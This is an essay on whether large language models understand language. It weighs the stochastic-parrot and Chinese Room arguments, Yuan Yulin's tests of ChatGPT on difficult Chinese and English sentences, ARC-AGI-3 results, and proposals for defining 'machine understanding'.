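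The other denial concerns how the models work. Emily Bender and colleagues called them "stochastic parrots" in 2021. In Yuan Yulin's summary of their argument, people communicate by working out what the other person believes and intends. A language model doesn't do this. It joins words according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning, and readers supply the coherence. On this view, its output cannot be a sign of understanding, because meaning plays no part in producing it.

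John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980, is an older argument of the same kind. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a book of instructions. The answers look fluent, but the person understands nothing. Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, replies that the story persuades us because we picture someone following a fixed rulebook. Modern systems learn, and researchers can partly see what goes on inside them. This weakens the comparison with the room but does not prove that the models understand. Their defenders still need to show that predicting words involves meaning.

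### Thirty-three sentences about tables

Yuan Yulin (2025), in *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么?* ("What did ChatGPT and other large language models get right?"), tries to show this. The argument has two premises:

1. People learn about the world by acting in it, and their writing contains much of what they learn.
2. To predict that writing well, a model has to pick up the knowledge it contains.

Yuan concludes that a model with enough text can build an approximate model of the world and so roughly understand language about it.

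Yuan's main example is the Chinese word for "table". He picked 33 of the first 500 sentences containing it in a language corpus. In one, a man kicks over a table and food goes all over the room. In another, a dog under a table eats the children's crumbs. A reader can learn from the 33 sentences what tables are made of, what shapes they come in, what people do at them and what happens if you hit your head on one. Yuan expects that many thousands of sentences would cover nearly everything people know about tables. He compares the model to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows of real things on a wall but still learn something about those things, though what they learn may be distorted.

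In the 2023 paper *人工智能大飞跃背景下的语言学理论思考* ("Linguistic theory and AI's great leap forward"), Yuan Yulin held that effective use of language has to be embodied. By 2025 his emphasis had changed, and he was asking whether theorists had exaggerated how much meaning depends on contact with the world.

The second premise is the doubtful one. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks led to today's models, defends it by saying that a model must understand a question to predict even the first word of the answer. But a system can predict well from an inaccurate model of the world. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review of the philosophy and cognitive science, gives one example on each side. Researchers trained a language model on legal move sequences from the board game Othello and used probes to recover the board position from its internal states. Another system,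 trained on taxi routes, predicted routes well, but its predictions implied a street map with impossible streets.

Yuan himself reports an experiment in which GPT-4 predicted how everyday actions, such as boiling water, change things, and was right only about 60% of the time. Good prediction is therefore some evidence of a model of the world, but researchers need more evidence to judge how good that model is.

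Another of Hinton's arguments concerns subjective experience. In his example, a chatbot has a camera and a robotic arm. Someone puts a prism in front of the camera, so the chatbot points to one side of an object that is straight ahead. When told about the prism, the chatbot replies that the object was straight ahead but that it had the subjective experience of seeing the object off to one side. Hinton thinks that when people speak of a subjective experience, they are describing how the world would have to be for their perception to be correct. In his view, the chatbot uses the words in the same way, so it has subjective experience in the same sense.

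Anyone who thinks that experience also has a felt quality will reject the first step. Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, whom Yuan also discusses, point out that a person who says "I am hungry" reports a bodily state, while a language model, which has no body, produces the same words because they are likely in the context. Yuan largely agrees, but adds that a model can still learn from text that hunger makes the stomach rumble, that distracted people can forget they are hungry, and that eating ends hunger. Someone blind from birth learns that grass is green in much the same way.

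The comparison slightly favors the model, since a blind person has other senses and knows what it is like to perceive something. But it shows that someone can lack one kind of experience and still use the words for it sensibly. The humanist can accept this and still say that the blind person's understanding of "green" is incomplete.

### Yuan Yulin's test of ChatGPT

In the other 2025 paper, *从三种复杂句看ChatGPT是不是随机鹦鹉*, Yuan also tested ChatGPT directly by questioning it in conversation about a small number of sentences he had chosen himself. He does not name the version, but some of the examples date from May 2024.

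The first group contained ambiguous references. One English passage began with the research and development of tunnelling machines and continued with "It has provided solid support". ChatGPT said that "It" referred to the machines, but corrected itself after Yuan pointed out that "it" is singular and "machines" plural. Yuan counts three possible readings of a Chinese sentence about Tolkien's opposition to biographies "of himself". ChatGPT found two of them and said which was more usual. Yuan calls the results in this group outstanding, but that seems generous because his hint nearly gave away the first answer.

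The next test used garden-path sentences, which readers first misread and then have to reinterpret. ChatGPT correctly explained some song lyrics of this type, including one about a hand passing through someone's black hair. It failed on a line by the writer Lin Jinlan, which means roughly that my mouth is among those cursing you and my hand is among those hitting you. ChatGPT interpreted the line as somebody ordering others to curse and hit. Yuan notes that the line puzzled Chinese readers too, and rates ChatGPT's performance on these sentences as ordinary.

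The third group contained clauses nested inside one another. ChatGPT could follow "we know they know we know they are lying", where each clause comes after the last, and concluded that they were lying. When Yuan replaced "know" with "believe", it correctly said that this was uncertain. It gave the same answer for 以为 (*yiwei*), missing that this verb often implies the belief is false.

ChatGPT did much worse when clauses interrupted each other, as in "the rat the cat the dog chased killed". Yuan asked it to translate a sentence of this kind from a book by the linguist Daniel Everett, who had apparently left out a verb by mistake. ChatGPT's translation was a string of fragments. It also declared the grammar correct, yet supplied the missing verb without acknowledging the addition. When Yuan repaired the sentence and gave some examples of the relations in it, ChatGPT could list who did what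 to whom but still could not translate it.

People also find these sentences very hard, so Yuan does not count the failure against ChatGPT. But people and ChatGPT may fail for different reasons. People lose track because they have to hold too many unfinished clauses in memory, and they can usually work the sentence out on paper. Yuan thinks ChatGPT failed because such sentences are rare in its training text. If so, it had not learned a general rule for nesting clauses that it could apply to an unusual case, which is closer to what the parrot argument predicts.

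Yuan concludes that language models can understand *linguistic* meaning, which a sentence gets from its words and grammar. They may miss *communicative* meaning, such as the feelings and social intentions behind what someone says. They lack *embodied* meaning, the bodily response that words can produce, as when hearing about tickling makes you want to laugh.

The distinction is useful, but the test supports only the first part of the conclusion. Yuan suggests that ChatGPT may not grasp the sense of loss in the lyrics, but he reports no questions about it. He bases his point about embodied meaning on the model's lack of a body, which he knew about before the test.

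### Newer models and unfamiliar tasks

The model Yuan tested is now old, but models still fall short of native speakers where a deeper pattern does not show fully in how words are distributed in text, according to Zhan Weidong in *从范式嬗变看语言学与人工智能的融合路径* ("How linguistics and AI could be integrated", 2026).

However, models have improved very quickly on unfamiliar tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts a player in a series of small interactive environments without instructions, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored below 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same setup and 100% on one adapted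 for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Chen and colleagues use an example to help interpret such scores. Suppose two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of measurements, and the other calculates it from the formula *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. The table includes the effects of air resistance and the formula does not, so the table might score 83% on a test and the formula 76%. But the formula still works for a time missing from the table. Testing the programs on new cases is therefore a better way to find out which has grasped something general about falling than comparing their original scores.

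ARC-AGI-3 consists of new cases, so a high score is good evidence that a model can work out rules it has not seen before. If the March scores counted as evidence against understanding, the November scores should count as evidence for it. But if developers trained their models on similar puzzles in the meantime, the environments had become more familiar. The gap between 70.3% and 100% also means that a score measures the model together with its setup. The test concerns rules and goals, so a model could solve every environment and still not understand that a patient's joke was a way of hiding fear.

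For a functionalist, the scores partly settle whether large language models understand. A humanist can accept all the scores and still say they are irrelevant to understanding, because no score can show whether a model experiences anything.

### Does a wider concept settle the dispute?

Xiao proposes integrating the humanist and functionalist views, letting the meaning of "machine understanding" grow richer as the technology develops, and moving towards an idea of understanding in which people and machines complement each other.

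Which view prevails depends on how the two are combined. If understanding requires both human experience and the right abilities, today's models don't have it and the humanists are right. If the abilities alone are enough, the functionalists are right. Xiao could say that there are two kinds of understanding, but then the two views would have only the word in common.

Chen and colleagues offer a more promising way to combine them. Perhaps the only way to form an adequate inner model of love is to have loved someone, but the understanding consists in the model, not the feeling. Experience would then be how people come to understand love, and a humanist could explain why it matters so much. Whether a machine could form the same model from text would need to be investigated. Humanists who think the experience is part of the understanding would still reject this proposal.

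Widening the concept has a different problem, which is that calling what language models do "machine understanding" does not tell us whether they have what people have. Yuan quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that whether machines can think is about as interesting as whether submarines can swim. If we decided to say that submarines swim, we would learn nothing about submarines. Hinton's answer in a 2024 interview depended on the definition of understanding. He said that the models understand if that means forming complex internal representations of a concept, but not if it means understanding it in the same way as people.

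Words also affect what people expect. Suppose a care home tells a family that its new robot understands their grandmother. The family will probably assume it notices when she is frightened. If "understands" now means it can analyse her sentences, they have been misled, even though the care home used the new definition correctly.

A defender of Xiao can reply that science often improves its concepts. People once judged temperature by how hot things felt, and physicists later defined the same property more exactly. That is a fair reply, but thermometers could show that someone's sense of heat was wrong. If the meaning of "machine understanding" expands to fit whatever the latest machines can do, no observation could show that a machine lacks it.

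The remedy is to set the conditions for understanding before looking at the results. Shen, Wang and Luo, in *机器有机器的理解* ("Machines have their own understanding"), come close to supplying such a condition for translation. They argue that a machine can understand language in its own way by learning how the meanings of parts combine into the meaning of a whole, and how the combinations in two languages correspond. A system that had only memorised phrases would fail on new combinations, which would show that it did not understand. By this standard, ChatGPT's trouble with Everett's sentence counts against it, at least for that kind of sentence. The taxi system would also fail if we required a coherent map as well as good predictions.

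Xiao's defender could adopt such conditions and revise them if they prove poor, as long as a revision can disqualify a machine that had counted as understanding as well as qualify one that had not. The concept of understanding could then develop without becoming empty. It would still be a concept of machine understanding and would leave open the humanist's question about experience.

### Keeping the senses apart

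Xiao wants to integrate the different senses of "understand", whereas Chen and colleagues want people to say which sense they mean. They think anyone who claims that a machine understands should first name the system and what it is supposed to understand, and then say what the understanding would consist in. "Does this model understand English grammar?" is therefore a better question than "Do language models understand?" Chen and colleagues describe two basic accounts of understanding, one based on a system's internal model and the other on its abilities. Either account can also require that the system acquired its model or abilities through the right kind of connection with the thing understood, and that it has the relevant experience.

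They imagine four scientists who disagree about whether an AI system understands anxiety. One has found features of anxiety represented inside it, another has tested its performance, a third has studied its history and a fourth asks whether it can feel anxious. All their findings could be correct, but the scientists will be arguing about different things until they say what they mean by understanding.

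This is clearer than Xiao's proposal, because it keeps the disagreement explicit and shows what evidence each side needs. It also explains why the answer may vary with the machine's purpose. Abilities may be all that matters in a model used only as a tool, but people may reasonably care about a therapist model's history and experience too. Chen and colleagues deliberately do not say which account is right, and a humanist may object to their starting point, because treating experience as optional already assumes that understanding could exist without it.

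Their account is most helpful with Xiao's third proposal. They distinguish asking what a model understands when a person helps it from asking what the person and the model understand as a unit. We already treat a group as a unit when we ask whether the scientific community understands consciousness. Although Wang and Cui deny that AI understands language as people do, they too expect people and machines to understand it together.

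Suppose a doctor uses a language model to read a letter from a patient in a language the doctor does not know. The model supplies the linguistic meaning, and the doctor, who has been ill and afraid, recognises what the patient is worried about. Together they may understand the letter better than either would alone. But the doctor sees only the translation. If the patient hinted at her fear through an odd choice of word and the model replaced it with an ordinary one, the doctor cannot recognise the hint. The partnership works only if the model can preserve meanings that, on the humanist view, it does not understand.
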